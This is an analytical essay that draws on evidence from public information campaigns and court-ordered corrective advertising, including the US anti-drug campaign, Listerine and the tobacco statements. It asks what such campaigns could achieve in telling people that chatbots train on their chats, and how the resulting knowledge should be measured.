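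The evidence on how long a campaign should last is inconsistent. Snyder and Hamilton found larger effects for campaigns of a year or less. In the review of product campaigns, the median gain was 10.0 points for campaigns of up to six months, 0.7 for those of seven to 13 months, and 19.7 for those of 21 months or more. Each of these groups had only four or five results, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

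### The American anti-drug campaign

The National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign is the biggest reason for caution about what public information campaigns can achieve. Congress required it by law in 1998, and the White House Office of National Drug Control Policy ran it. Its advertisements told 9- to 18-year-olds to reject drugs, especially marijuana, and told parents to talk to their children and keep track of where they were. Hornik and Jacobsohn (2009) report in *The Best Laid Plans* that the government spent nearly $1 billion on the campaign between 1998 and 2004.

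The office consulted more than 200 experts when planning the campaign. Advertising agencies made most of the advertisements free of charge, and media companies had to match each paid slot with a donation of equal value. The average young person could expect to see 2.5 of the advertisements a week. Officials predicted that attitudes would change within one to two years and drug use within two to three.

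Congress also required an evaluation, for which the National Institute on Drug Abuse hired the research company Westat under contracts worth $42.7 million. Westat worked with the University of Pennsylvania. Interviewers visited young people at home in four rounds between 1999 and 2004 (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008, *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths*). They interviewed 8,117 in the first round and 5,126 in the last. Participants heard the sensitive questions through headphones and answered on a touch screen, so their parents could not listen in.

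The campaign was already running nationwide when the interviews began, so Westat had neither a comparison group nor a survey from before the launch. It had to compare young people who had seen more of the advertisements with those who had seen fewer. It took three precautions against recall bias:

- Interviewers played participants recent advertisements mixed with some that had never been broadcast. About 11% claimed to have seen a fake one, against 45% for the real ones.
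- Westat estimated how likely each person was to see many advertisements, given their family, education, media use and other characteristics. It then compared people with similar odds but different actual exposure.
- It checked whether exposure in one round predicted answers in the next, since later opinions cannot cause earlier viewing.

The anti-drug campaign reached most young people. More than 94% reported seeing or hearing anti-drug advertising at least monthly, and 54% remembered seeing specific television advertisements from the campaign at least weekly. But the share using marijuana was the same in 2004 as in 2000, and those who had seen more of the campaign were no more opposed to the drug.

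Some results went in the wrong direction. Among young people who did not use marijuana, 82.3% of those who had seen fewer than four advertisements a month said in the next round that they definitely intended not to use it, compared with 78.4% of those who had seen 12 or more. Those who had seen more advertisements also came to believe that more of their peers used marijuana, and in one comparison between rounds they were slightly more likely to start.

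In October 2002, partly because of Westat's early findings, the office refocused the campaign on 14- to 16-year-olds and the harmful consequences of marijuana, and began testing every television advertisement before broadcasting it. Westat's final report, *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign* (Orwin, Cadell and colleagues, 2006), found little evidence that the new version helped young people either. Parents who had seen more of the campaign talked to their children about drugs more, but there was little sign that this affected what their children did.

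Hornik and Jacobsohn suggest that the advertisements carried an unintended message. A teenager who sees two or three warnings about marijuana every week may reasonably conclude that many people her age are smoking it, and then find it more acceptable. This possible mechanism would explain the pattern in perceptions of peers. They also suggest a simpler reason for the lack of benefit, which is that American teenagers had already heard from schools, parents and earlier advertising that drugs were bad, and the campaign added about a minute a week.

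The White House office rejected the evaluation, saying that Westat's method was unsuitable and that the campaign had since changed. It credited the campaign with contributing to a 19% fall in teenage drug use between 2001 and 2005. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, reviewed the dispute in *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006) and judged Westat's methods sound. They noted that one national survey showed drug use falling before the campaign's main phase began, so something else must have started the decline. The White House office had itself written in 2001 that such surveys could not show whether the campaign had caused a change. The auditors advised Congress to consider limiting the campaign's funding until there was credible evidence of success, and Congress cut the budget from $99 million in 2007 to $60 million in 2008.

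Magura (2012), in *Failure of Intervention or Failure of Evaluation*, makes a stronger criticism. Westat tested whether exposure in one survey round predicted later outcomes, and 25 of the 30 correlations were not statistically significant. The claim that the campaign led more young people to start using marijuana rests on one of six correlations. At the usual significance threshold, chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 30 tests. Westat also never tested whether young people's views in one round predicted how many advertisements they remembered in the next. Magura would have randomly assigned media markets to receive the campaign or go without it, and would have used drug tests instead of self-reports.

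Magura also argues that the evaluation could not have detected a success, because repeated anti-drug messages might have made teenagers less willing to admit using marijuana. But such underreporting would have made the campaign look more effective than it was, and the evaluation still found no benefit. Magura, too, thinks the campaign probably failed. The evidence that it did no good is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

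Other research on the campaign is more favourable, at least for some groups. Scheier (2010) reanalysed the same survey with a different statistical model in *Influence of a Nationwide Social Marketing Campaign on Adolescent Drug Use*, and the findings differ from those of earlier reports. The auditors describe an experiment in 45 South Dakota high schools, in which marijuana use was lower among students who had both an extended drug prevention course and weekly exposure to the advertisements. Neither had a substantial effect alone. However, randomised studies of other anti-drug messages are no more encouraging than Westat's report. *Can mass media campaigns prevent young people from using drugs?*, from the European Union's drugs agency (EUDA), pooled them and found no effect on drug use and a weak effect on intentions.

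Some campaigns aimed at teenagers appear to work. *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* estimates that the US Food and Drug Administration's anti-smoking advertisements kept 348,398 young people from starting to smoke between 2014 and 2016. That figure also comes from comparing people with different exposure, so some of the same caution applies.

### What carries over to AI data

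Campaigns are good at encouraging acts like turning off training in a chatbot. Changing the setting is free, takes under a minute, doesn't require overcoming an addiction, and mostly needs doing only once for one account on one product. It is less simple for people who use several chatbots or browsers. A campaign would probably do less to change how careful people are about what they type, because that is a habit.

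A campaign about AI data would also tell many people something new. American teenagers had heard many times that drugs were harmful, whereas most of the chatbot users in Grosse and Ebert's survey did not know about training. Snyder and Hamilton found that new information increased a campaign's effect, partly because more people noticed it. This advantage will shrink as journalists and the companies tell more people.

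Seat belts, the most impressive result in the table, are a poor guide here because police enforced their use. The police do not stop people for leaving a training setting on, and a regulator has no good reason to want them to. An r of about .05 for behaviour and .10 for knowledge is a more realistic expectation. If 36% of an audience knew about training beforehand, a campaign with the average effect on knowledge would raise that to about 45%. If 10% had opted out, a campaign with the average effect on behaviour would raise that to about 13%. The gain in knowledge can satisfy the entitlement argument, but the safety argument depends on the gain in opt-outs.

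How often a campaign repeats its message depends mostly on its budget and on what the order requires. OpenAI's newspaper advertisements ran on a single day in May 2023, far short of the weekly exposure that LiveLighter bought for its audience. Six months on radio and television could have come much closer, but the Garante's 2024 order set no minimum level of exposure. Whatever people learned would probably have faded afterwards.

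For users, the equivalent of a free bicycle helmet would be a link that opens the right setting, which could appear in online advertisements or as a code on a poster or television screen. For non-users, it would be a short objection form that doesn't require web addresses or examples.

If Hornik and Jacobsohn are right about the anti-drug campaign's marijuana ads, opening an ad with a striking figure, such as how few people have changed the setting, could persuade viewers that leaving it alone is normal and therefore fine. An ad can avoid that risk by telling people what the company does with their chats and how to stop it.

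It may also be a mistake to let a company write the message. In the late 1990s, tobacco companies began running campaigns against youth smoking. Wakefield and colleagues report that teenagers with high exposure to Philip Morris's advertisements for parents saw smoking as less harmful and were more likely to intend to smoke. One theory is that the advertisements gave hardly any reason not to smoke except being a teenager, which made cigarettes seem grown-up. Alcohol companies' campaigns for safe drinking did not change how people drank, because viewers found the messages ambiguous. No regulator had ordered either industry to run these campaigns or to have the text approved, as Italy's regulator did with OpenAI.

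## What happened when companies were ordered to correct the record

A company has less room to soften a message when a court or regulator writes it. American authorities have dictated corrections to the maker of a mouthwash and to the largest cigarette companies, and researchers measured how many people noticed and what they believed afterwards. These cases are the closest precedents for Italy's orders to OpenAI, but the American companies had made false claims to the public for decades, whereas the Garante mainly faulted OpenAI for telling people too little.

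### Listerine

Listerine's makers recommended it for colds and sore throats from the time it went on sale in 1879. In 1975 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, concluded that it helped with neither. Viruses cause colds, and Listerine kills only some of the bacteria in the mouth. The FTC ordered the manufacturer, Warner-Lambert, to drop the claims and to add a sentence to every advertisement: "Contrary to prior advertising, Listerine will not help prevent colds or sore throats or ..."

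The order gave the company little discretion. In print, the correction had to be in type at least as large as the main text and separate from it. On television, viewers had to hear and read it at the same time, with no music or other sound. Warner-Lambert had to include the correction until it had spent about $10 million on Listerine advertising, its average annual budget over the ten years to March 1972. A hearing judge had earlier set a fixed period of two years, which the company could have waited out by not advertising. Under the spending rule, a pause only delayed the correction. Such a rule would have had little effect on OpenAI in 2023, when the company had no marketing department.

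Warner-Lambert appealed and lost. In *Warner-Lambert Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted that the FTC may order a correction when false advertising has helped create a belief that matters to buyers and will outlast the advertising. The evidence came from the company's own market surveys, in which about 70% of consumers remembered colds and sore throats as a main theme of Listerine's advertising. In summer, after about six months without such claims, 64% still did. About 60% thought Listerine was one of the best mouthwashes against colds.

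The court did strike out "Contrary to prior advertising". It reasoned that the words could only draw attention to the correction, which the rules on type and sound already did, or humiliate the advertiser. Humiliation might suit a deliberate deception, but Warner-Lambert could plausibly say it had made the cold claims in good faith, because the FTC had reviewed them five times between 1932 and 1962 without acting. Judge Robb dissented, partly because the order stopped the company from running truthful advertisements about bad breath unless they also mentioned colds.

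The correction worked well in the laboratory. In *A Comparison of the Listerine Corrective Advertisement with Specially Designed Corrective Messages*, Armstrong, Gurol and Russ showed people a deceptive Listerine commercial and then one of three corrections. The first was the real television advertisement, an old commercial about bad breath with the court-approved sentence added. The others were specially made messages, one from the company and one from the FTC. Each person's score combined how strongly they believed three false claims with how much those claims would matter to a purchase. The average score fell by 62% after the real advertisement, 73% after the company's message and 71% after the FTC's.

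The same sentence had far less effect outside the laboratory. After 18 months of the actual campaign, Armstrong and his co-authors found a drop of only 21% in a similar measure, and a separate survey found that belief in the cold claims had fallen by 11%. The website Shaping Tomorrow's World, which gives the campaign's length as 16 months, reports that more than half of consumers still named Listerine's supposed medicinal effects as a key reason for buying it.

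Some of the gap comes from how the experiment worked. Participants had just watched the deceptive commercial, so the correction was partly removing an impression that the researchers had refreshed minutes earlier. They also had to watch the correction, while Armstrong and colleagues suspected that viewers at home did not notice a new sentence in a commercial they had seen many times. Gurol and Sotnick's *Does Corrective Advertising Affect the True Claims?* quotes research by the Burke company for the FTC that is consistent with this. Viewers understood that the commercial's main purpose was to promote the product, and the correction did not significantly change how well the sales message came across.

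Even the 11% drop may overstate the campaign's effect, because belief in the cold claims might have fallen anyway. At the FTC's hearings, one expert predicted that belief would stay at about 60% for two years after the claims stopped, and another predicted that it would fall by no more than 5% a year. If the first was right, the campaign caused the whole drop. If belief was already falling by 5% a year, it would have dropped by 7% or 8% without any correction.

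### STP

The FTC chose a cheaper method for STP, a motor oil additive company. In 1978 STP settled allegations about its oil treatment and oil filter by paying a $500,000 penalty and spending $200,000 on notices in magazines and newspapers, according to the FTC. The notices told readers that the agency had taken action. They resembled OpenAI's newspaper pages of May 2023 more than the Listerine commercials did, because they were separate from ordinary advertising and STP did not have to repeat them until a budget ran out.

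Researchers tested the STP notices in a national field study because they distrusted the method used in most earlier work, which was to show advertisements to students in a laboratory. Those studies had also often used messages and measures with little connection to what regulators wanted to know. A field study tests a campaign as people meet it, among everything else in a newspaper, and the Listerine figures show how much that can change the results.

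Even after the notices, STP, by then under a different owner, agreed to pay $888,000 to settle charges that its advertising for another engine product had broken the same 1976 FTC order.

### The tobacco statements

The largest corrective campaign came out of a lawsuit that the US Department of Justice filed against the cigarette companies in 1999 under a law against racketeering. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had deceived the public for about fifty years and ordered them to publish statements on five subjects: the harm from smoking, how addictive it is, the false promise of "light" and "low tar" cigarettes, how cigarettes were designed to deliver more nicotine, and the harm from secondhand smoke.

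The companies appealed, and the first statement appeared eleven years after the judgment. An appeals court upheld the order in 2009 but required the statements to be "factual and uncontroversial", and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. The companies kept disputing the wording and got two lines removed, one saying that they had "deliberately deceived the American public" and another that introduced what followed as the truth.

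The statements finally ran in Sunday newspapers from 26 November 2017 and on network television from the next day, Monday to Thursday evenings for a year. They appeared on company websites in June 2018 and in leaflets on cigarette packs in November 2018. Shop displays took longer because the companies were still fighting them in court in 2020.

In *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*, Chido-Amajuoyi, Yu and colleagues (2019) measured the early reach of the court-ordered statements with a national postal survey of 3,484 adults. Between January and May 2018, 40.6% of adults and 50.5% of smokers said they had seen the statements in the previous six months. Reach was lower among people aged 18 to 34 (37.4%), people in households earning under $35,000 (37.5%) and people with no education beyond high school (34.5%). After the researchers adjusted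 for other characteristics, only the education gap and the difference between smokers and people who had never smoked remained clear. The age and income gaps could be due to chance.

These figures rely on people's memories and so are subject to recall bias, but television ratings give a similar picture. Timberlake and Pechmann, in *Broadcast reach and self-reported exposure to court-ordered corrective statements on cigarette harms*, estimated that the broadcasts reached 43.5% of television-viewing households by the end of April 2018. They added up the average audiences of 32 programmes, assuming that no household watched more than one of them and that the same households watched each programme every time. The first assumption overstates reach and the second understates it, so the close match with the survey may be partly luck.

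The companies bought 111 television spots in those five months for $15.3 million, and placed 102 statements in 27 newspapers for $7 million. The television spots totalled about 152 rating points, or roughly 7 a week, far short of the 100 a week that seem necessary to change behaviour. Households that the broadcasts reached saw a statement about twice every three months. Kostygina, Szczypka and colleagues (2019), in *Exposure and reach of the US court-mandated corrective statements advertising campaign*, also looked for a response on Twitter and found 13,846 posts. Most came from institutions, news organisations and automated accounts, and about 60% appeared in the first week.

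By comparison, the US government's own "Tips from Former Smokers" campaign reached almost 80% of smokers in three months. The court told the companies which topics to cover and which media to use, but it did not require them to reach a minimum share of the public, and they had no commercial reason to do more than the order required. The Garante's orders had the same weakness.

Putting the statements on packs seems to have helped them reach smokers. In the 2019 round of the survey, 64.3% of smokers reported seeing a statement, up from 50.5%, while the figure for non-smokers stayed at 39%. The survey question had also changed. It now covered twelve months and mentioned websites and packs, which might have prompted more people to say yes. But it would probably have prompted non-smokers as well, so the packs are the more likely explanation. Timberlake and Pechmann reached much the same conclusion.

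The shop displays had reached a similar share of the public by 2024. *Point-of-sale, court-ordered, cigarette-related corrective statements* (2026), a survey of 7,278 adults, reports that 36.5% had seen them, including 52.9% of smokers. Among people who had seen them, 53.6% trusted the information and 49.3% supported the court's order. Of the smokers who had seen them, 41.1% said the displays had made them think about quitting. The survey cannot show how many would have thought about it without a display, and in 2019 about 60% of smokers were already seriously considering quitting within six months.

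### Whether beliefs changed

Experiments on the tobacco statements mostly found gains. In *Can Corrective Ad Statements Based on U.S. v. Philip Morris USA Inc*, Tangari, Kees and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 390 adults to see either no advertisement or one of three versions of a text that health organisations had proposed to the court. Participants then rated their agreement with correct statements from 1 to 7. The table compares people who saw no advertisement with those who saw the text alone.

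| Subject | Smokers, no advertisement | Smokers, text | Non-smokers, no advertisement | Non-smokers, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking is harmful | 5.41 | 5.83 | 6.22 | 6.39 |
| Smoking is addictive | 6.01 | 6.14 | 6.37 | 6.39 |
| Other people's smoke is harmful | 4.56 | 5.08 | 5.88 | 6.09 |
| Companies deceived the public | 4.06 | 4.99 | 5.71 | 6.16 |
| Companies designed cigarettes to deliver nicotine | 4.81 | 5.65 | 5.77 | 6.03 |
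| "Light" cigarettes are no healthier | 5.09 | 5.84 | 5.55 | 6.09 |

Because participants were randomly assigned, the groups differed only in what they saw, apart from chance, so the text must have caused the overall gain. But the researchers asked participants to read the advertisement carefully and measured their beliefs immediately afterwards. The experiment tests whether the text can teach people who read it. It can't show how many people would read it in a Sunday newspaper, or what they would remember months later.

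The health organisations feared that the companies would surround the text with distracting pictures, so one version had a woman and a blue sky behind it. It worked about as well as the others, which is unsurprising because participants, unlike someone leafing through a newspaper, had been told to ignore the picture.

Gains in knowledge can also disappear quickly. Timberlake and Pechmann describe a 2011 experiment in which about two-thirds of participants initially did not know that other people's smoke can cause heart disease. Each corrective statement improved participants' knowledge, but for less than a week. Chido-Amajuoyi and colleagues cite apparently the same experiment as evidence that the statements were highly effective at reversing misconceptions. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a large effect can fade quickly.

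*A Longitudinal Assessment of Corrective Advertising*, by Berry, Burton and colleagues, is the most direct test of the real campaign. It followed 470 smokers and non-smokers while the campaign ran and found that the campaign did not change either group's beliefs about smoking. Because the researchers measured beliefs rather than asking who remembered the advertisements, recall bias cannot explain the result. The sample was not random, however, and it was small for detecting the kind of effect a limited campaign would have.

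The experiments and this study need not conflict. Suppose everyone who saw a statement gained 0.6 points on the seven-point scale, about the average gain on "light" cigarettes in the experiment, and 41% of people saw one. The population average would rise by about 0.25 points at first. If four-fifths of that gain had faded by the next survey, 0.05 points would remain, which a sample of 470 could easily be too small to detect. The finding by Berry and colleagues is therefore good evidence that the campaign did not shift public beliefs much, but weak evidence that people who read the statements learned nothing.

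A third kind of study has more favourable results. In *Association of Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements* (Chido-Amajuoyi, Agaku and colleagues, 2020), 65.8% of smokers who had seen several of the statements were seriously considering quitting, against 53.0% of those who had seen none. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, smokers who had seen several had roughly twice the odds of intending to quit (odds ratio 2.19, 95% confidence interval 1.10 to 4.34). Seeing only one made no clear difference.

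The survey questioned each person once, so recall bias could explain this result. The researchers found no link between seeing the statements and having tried to quit in the past year, but this is also inconclusive because some of those attempts must have come before the smoker saw any statements. The survey does show that smokers who remembered more of the statements were more likely to want to quit, but this could be true even if the campaign did not work.

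I put the most weight on the study that followed people over time because it is the only one of the three that observed the actual campaign and measured change.

 

### Side effects on trust and on true claims

The Listerine campaign seems to have done only slight damage to Warner-Lambert, though advertisers have long complained that forced corrections do harm beyond removing the false belief. In *The Effects of Corrective Advertising on Company Image*, Armstrong, Franke and Russ (1982) examined four rounds of national telephone surveys during the campaign and found a small but statistically significant drop in the company's image.

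The evidence on how corrections affect true beliefs is mixed. In two early experiments that Gurol and Sotnick review, the Listerine correction also weakened the true belief that the mouthwash kills germs. A third experiment found no such effect. In their own test, with 108 students, the correction listed what Listerine was good for, and belief in those uses rose. On a scale from 1 to 16 that combined belief with importance, the company's version of the correction raised the score for treating insect bites from 5.3 to 8.6. A correction that lets a company list its product's merits can also serve as an advertisement, which the Garante tried to prevent when it asked OpenAI for a "non-marketing" campaign.

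Court-ordered advertisements about AI could also make people doubt true claims, most likely the claim that the opt-out works. Someone who learns from such an advertisement that a company trained on her chats without clearly telling her may doubt that the opt-out setting does anything, and so not use it.

An admission of wrongdoing could make this worse, but it could also make people pay attention. American courts removed the admission from both the Listerine and the tobacco texts. Timberlake and Pechmann describe a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which the final tobacco statements increased smokers' intentions to quit. Versions that added personal testimonies and lines about the industry's deception increased them further. Because the two elements were added together, we cannot tell how much the admission contributed.

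### Whether AI data leaves more room to learn

Most adults already knew the main facts about smoking, so the campaign had little room to improve their knowledge (a ceiling effect). In the 2010 experiment, people who had seen no advertisement rated the addictiveness of smoking at 6 or more out of 7, and reading the text barely changed the ratings. Gains were larger on less familiar subjects, such as "light" cigarettes.

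On that evidence, a campaign about AI data should do better. Most chatbot users in Grosse and Ebert's survey did not know about training on chats, and few believed that it did not happen. Telling people something new is probably easier than changing a belief they think they have good reason to hold. Armstrong and colleagues thought the Listerine belief persisted partly because personal experience seemed to support it, since anyone who gargles during a cold eventually recovers. Chatbot users have no comparable experience that would seem to prove their chats are not training data.

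The case against such campaigns starts with the finding on secondhand smoke. Most participants had never heard that it causes heart disease, which made this the tobacco fact most like an AI data risk. They learned it easily, but the gain was gone within a week. Schools, doctors and health warnings remind people of well-known facts about smoking, whereas people may hear a new fact about training data only from the campaign.

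Unfamiliar messages may also be harder to notice or remember. In *Population prevalence and predictors of self-reported exposure*, a second analysis of the 2018 survey, Blake and colleagues (2019) report that 34.7% of adults remembered the statement on the health effects of smoking, but only 11.4% remembered the one on cigarette design. Either fewer people came across the second statement or it was less memorable, and a message about model training could have the same problem.

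People who know little beforehand are therefore more likely to learn a lot right away, but repetition also matters more for them. A single day of newspaper pages, or a television schedule as light as the tobacco companies', would probably not produce a lasting gain.

The tobacco results are more encouraging about reaching non-users. In 2018, 38.6% of people who had never smoked said they had seen the statements. But only 7.9% of people who saw the shop displays in 2024 wanted to look for more information about the risks of smoking, and filing an objection to AI training takes more effort than looking for information.

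## What counts as understanding AI data risks, and how it is measured

Surveys of what Americans remembered made the court-ordered tobacco statements look fairly successful, but the study that followed people's beliefs over time suggested that the campaign had changed little. Anyone evaluating a campaign about AI data would also have to choose between measuring what people remember and measuring what they believe. Most published figures on data protection come from asking people what they have heard of.

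### Four kinds of knowledge

Reports on data protection often give one figure for "awareness", a term that can mean any of four things. Each needs its own question, as these examples about chatbot training show.

| Kind of knowledge | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Recognition: having heard of something | Have you heard that some companies train chatbots on their users' conversations? |
| Self-rated knowledge: how much people think they know | How well do you understand what chatbot companies do with your conversations? |
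| Tested knowledge: giving the correct answer | If someone uses ChatGPT's free plan and never changes the settings, may OpenAI train its models on her chats? (Yes, no, don't know) |
| Ability to apply a fact | Please open the chatbot you use most and stop the company from training on your chats. |

A recognition question, such as whether ChatGPT's free plan uses chats for training by default, states the fact it is meant to test. The correct answer is yes, but someone who has never thought about training can also say yes because it sounds plausible. Self-ratings depend on whom people compare themselves with. Test questions avoid both problems, but they go out of date when a company changes its defaults, as Anthropic did in 2025. Watching people look for a setting gives the best evidence of ability, but researchers can't do it in a postal or telephone survey.

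People can have one kind of knowledge without another. A user may switch off training by following a friend's instructions without learning that this covers only new chats. Another may know that the setting exists but give up looking for it. The European Commission's *The General Data Protection Regulation* (2019), a summary of an opinion poll, reports that 26% of the social network users who had tried to change their privacy settings found it difficult. Of those who had never tried, 27% said they did not know how. FRA, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, found that 23% of women and 16% of men did not know how to turn off location settings. These figures are all self-reported, and nobody observed people trying to change the settings.

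Researchers need to test people's knowledge to show that a campaign taught them correct facts. To act on those facts, people must also be able to find the relevant setting. High recognition of a campaign shows only that some message reached them. *How online privacy literacy supports self-data protection and self-determination* treats factual knowledge as one of four dimensions of privacy literacy, and argues that more literate people could press for better conditions for everyone as well as protect themselves.

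### What the GDPR surveys measured

The European Commission regularly polls people in all member states through its Eurobarometer surveys. It surveyed 27,524 people about the GDPR in March 2019, ten months after the law took effect. In spring 2024, it surveyed 26,346 people for *Justice, Rights and Values* (2024).

| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the GDPR | 67% | 72% |
| Had heard of it and said they knew what it was | 36% | 40% |
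| Had heard of a national data protection authority | 57% | 68% |
| Had heard of one and said they knew which authority it was | 20% | 24% |

These figures are all self-reported. Interviewers accepted "yes, and you know what it is" without asking what the law does, and they did not ask anyone to name the authority, so some of the 24% probably had the wrong one in mind. In 2024, 29% of Italians, the audience for the Garante's campaign, said they knew what the GDPR was, which was below average.

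Recognition of a data protection authority grew by 11 percentage points, the largest rise in the table, but 7 of those points came from people who said they did not know which authority it was. The question describes the authority's job, so respondents could reasonably guess that one exists without having heard of it.

The wording of the GDPR question changed between the two polls. In 2019, interviewers asked whether people had heard of the GDPR, which "came into force in 2018". In 2024, they asked whether people had ever "heard, read or seen anything" about it, and described it as EU rules that help individuals control the collection and processing of their personal information. The newer question is easier to say yes to, and people who have just heard what a law is for may feel that they know it. The question about the authority hardly changed, although in 2024 it came straight after a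 second explanation of the GDPR.

The 2019 average also includes the United Kingdom, which had left the EU by 2024. In a separate 2019 survey, FRA asked a yes-or-no question and found that 69% of people in the 27 remaining countries had heard of the GDPR. The real rise may therefore be nearer 3 points than 5. The two polls are comparable enough to show that recognition did not fall, but not to measure a small increase.

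A 2021 poll makes the trend harder to interpret. The Commission reports that recognition of the GDPR fell by 5 points between 2021 and 2024, which would put it at about 77% in 2021. But because of the pandemic, pollsters in 2021 replaced their usual interviews with web questionnaires in 11 countries, and for part of the sample in five more. Portugal, Estonia, Ireland, Belgium and Lithuania, which had the five largest falls, were all among those 11. Recognition of EU laws on equal treatment at work, racial equality and parental leave also fell, by 4 points each.

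Reported awareness of all these laws probably fell at once because of the survey method, not because Europeans forgot them. People who fill in web questionnaires may have heard of more laws, or be more willing to say so, than people interviewed at home. This makes 2019 a better baseline for 2024 than 2021, despite the change in wording.

The Commission did run a campaign between the 2019 and 2024 polls. On 13 June 2019, about three months after the first interviews, it began encouraging people to read privacy statements and adjust their privacy settings, according to the European Commission's *Data Protection Regulation one year on* (2019). National authorities were informing people too, as the GDPR requires. But nobody can credit the rise to campaigns alone, for several reasons:

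- The GDPR applied in every member state from the same day, so there was no comparable group that it, and the publicity about it, had not reached.
- People also heard of the law from consent notices on websites, at work and in the news, including reports of the ChatGPT ban in Italy.
- Recognition of a data protection authority had already risen by 20 points between 2015 and 2019, before the Commission's campaign began.
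- The Commission's campaign was about reading statements and changing settings, and the polls in the table did not measure whether people had learned to do either.

The 2024 poll was the second of three that the Commission planned, and the third does not seem to have appeared. Newer Eurobarometer polls cover related subjects. In 2025, 59% of Europeans knew that fundamental rights also apply online, and the share was falling, according to the Lisbon Council's *Awareness of Online Applicability of the Fundamental Rights*. In 2026, 47% said the misuse of personal data affected them personally, the European Commission reported, and 39% named privacy or data protection as a barrier to using AI, according to Digital Watch's *Child safety concerns dominate Europe's digital agenda*. Both 2026 figures measure concern, and people can worry a lot about their data while knowing little about what companies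 do with it.

### Tests of privacy knowledge

The Online Privacy Literacy Scale (OPLIS) is a test with right and wrong answers. *Entwicklung und Validierung der Online-Privatheitskompetenzskala (OPLIS)* (2017), the German paper that introduced it, describes how the researchers reduced 113 knowledge questions to 20. The questions cover what institutions do with data, the technical side of data protection, the law, and how people can protect themselves.

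The researchers ran three studies, with a final sample of 1,945 German internet users, to check whether the test measured what it was designed to measure. The results supported a single overall score alongside the four topics. People with higher scores also rated their own knowledge more highly and took more steps to protect their data.

A positive correlation between scores and self-ratings shows that people who know more also tend to think they know more, but it doesn't show that their self-ratings are accurate. If everyone overrated themselves by the same amount, the correlation would still be perfect. A campaign could also raise everyone's confidence without teaching them anything, and it would look successful in an evaluation that relied on self-ratings.

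Trepte and Masur (2015), in *Online-Privatheitskompetenz in Deutschland*, tested a representative sample of 2,100 Germans on related questions. The average person answered about 12 of 30 correctly. On a question close to the position of non-users in AI training, 36% did not know that social network operators also collect information on people who don't use their networks. About 44% did not know that they had a legal right to see the data a service held about them, and 49% could not say what a cookie is.

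These questions are all relevant because they concern personal data, but researchers wrote them years before ChatGPT, so none covers training AI on chats. Some are outdated in other ways, such as one about which data the US National Security Agency could access. An evaluator could keep the method and replace most of the questions.

For *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (2023), Turow, Lelkes and colleagues gave 17 true-or-false statements to a representative sample of 2,014 American adults in 2022. About 14 of the statements concerned personal data, and none concerned AI training. The researchers chose facts that they thought would help people use the commercial internet to their benefit, although some, such as whether large cities have banned police use of facial recognition, would help most people little in practice.

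Only 44% of respondents knew that a website with a privacy policy may still share their information without permission. Turow and colleagues graded the answers like a school exam, and 77% of respondents failed, with nine or fewer correct answers, while only one earned an A.

The failure rate overstates how wrong people were, because a "don't know" counted the same as a wrong answer. Someone who tossed a coin for every statement would get ten or more right about 31% of the time, but only about 23% of respondents did. Respondents did worse largely because they often chose "don't know" instead of guessing. It made up 23% to 58% of answers, depending on the statement.

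A campaign designer needs to know how many people are uninformed and how many are misinformed, because the first group needs information and the second needs a correction. When asked about privacy policies, 23% of people said they didn't know, and 33% wrongly believed that a policy guarantees no sharing without permission. Any test about AI training should therefore offer "don't know" as an answer and report it separately.

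The survey also shows how much self-ratings depend on wording. 69% of respondents agreed that they trust themselves to make the right decisions about their digital data, which looks like overconfidence in a group where 77% failed the quiz. But 60% agreed that they do not understand how digital marketers learn about them, and 80% were not sure they were taking the right steps to protect their data. Turow and colleagues think the 69% meant that they trusted themselves more than they trusted marketers. A regulator could make the public look confident or confused by choosing which statement to use.

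### AI literacy scales

Measures of AI literacy are less useful for evaluating a campaign about data because few of their questions concern data. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026) measured AI literacy by asking a representative Dutch panel to rate themselves on five statements. One was about recognising when a website or app uses AI to tailor content to them, and another was about knowing how to access the data AI systems use to do this.

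The researchers report a reliability of .90 for the five statements, where 1 is the maximum, so people who rated themselves highly on one statement usually did so on the others. Reliability would also be high if people consistently overrated themselves, so it does not show that they know what they say they know.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the opposite approach and uses three factual questions, whose correct answers are face recognition, the company Anthropic, and deepfakes. People counted as having high AI knowledge only if they got all three right. None of the questions concerns personal data, so someone could pass without knowing that Anthropic, or any other developer, trains on users' chats.

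*From Perception to Action* (2026) compares self-ratings with test results, though about energy use rather than data. Of 77 chatbot users, 40 said they were well aware of how much energy the systems use, but 68 misestimated it. Even if all nine people who estimated correctly were among the 40, at least 31 of those 40 were wrong. The sample is small, and estimating energy use is harder than knowing whether a company trains on chats. Still, the result is a good reason to test what people know about AI data rather than rely on their saying they are well aware.

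### What people know about training on their data

The most direct figures on training still come from Grosse and Ebert's 2024 survey of British chatbot users. About 36% knew about training, but only 14.1% said they knew they could opt out. Even if everyone who knew about the opt-out also knew about training, at most two in five of those who knew about training could have known they could opt out. Asking people to find the setting would probably have given a lower figure.

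Nobody seems to have published a newer survey with the same questions, even though Anthropic has since changed its default and Meta has begun training on Europeans' posts. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 about their use of chatbots, trust in them and opinions of them. Of these adults, 70% were worried about the risks and 89% rated their own digital skills as good or very good. But the researchers did not ask what people knew about how their chats are used. The question matters more as people confide more in chatbots, and 31% of weekly users said they used them for personal and emotional support.

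The British figures may not be representative. Enock and Margetts recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid research volunteers, and about 68% of their sample used a chatbot at least weekly, compared with 35% of the British public in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that they cite. Grosse and Ebert used the same platform. Its members apparently use chatbots more than other people and may know more about them, so the share of ordinary British users who knew about training in 2024 was perhaps below 36%.

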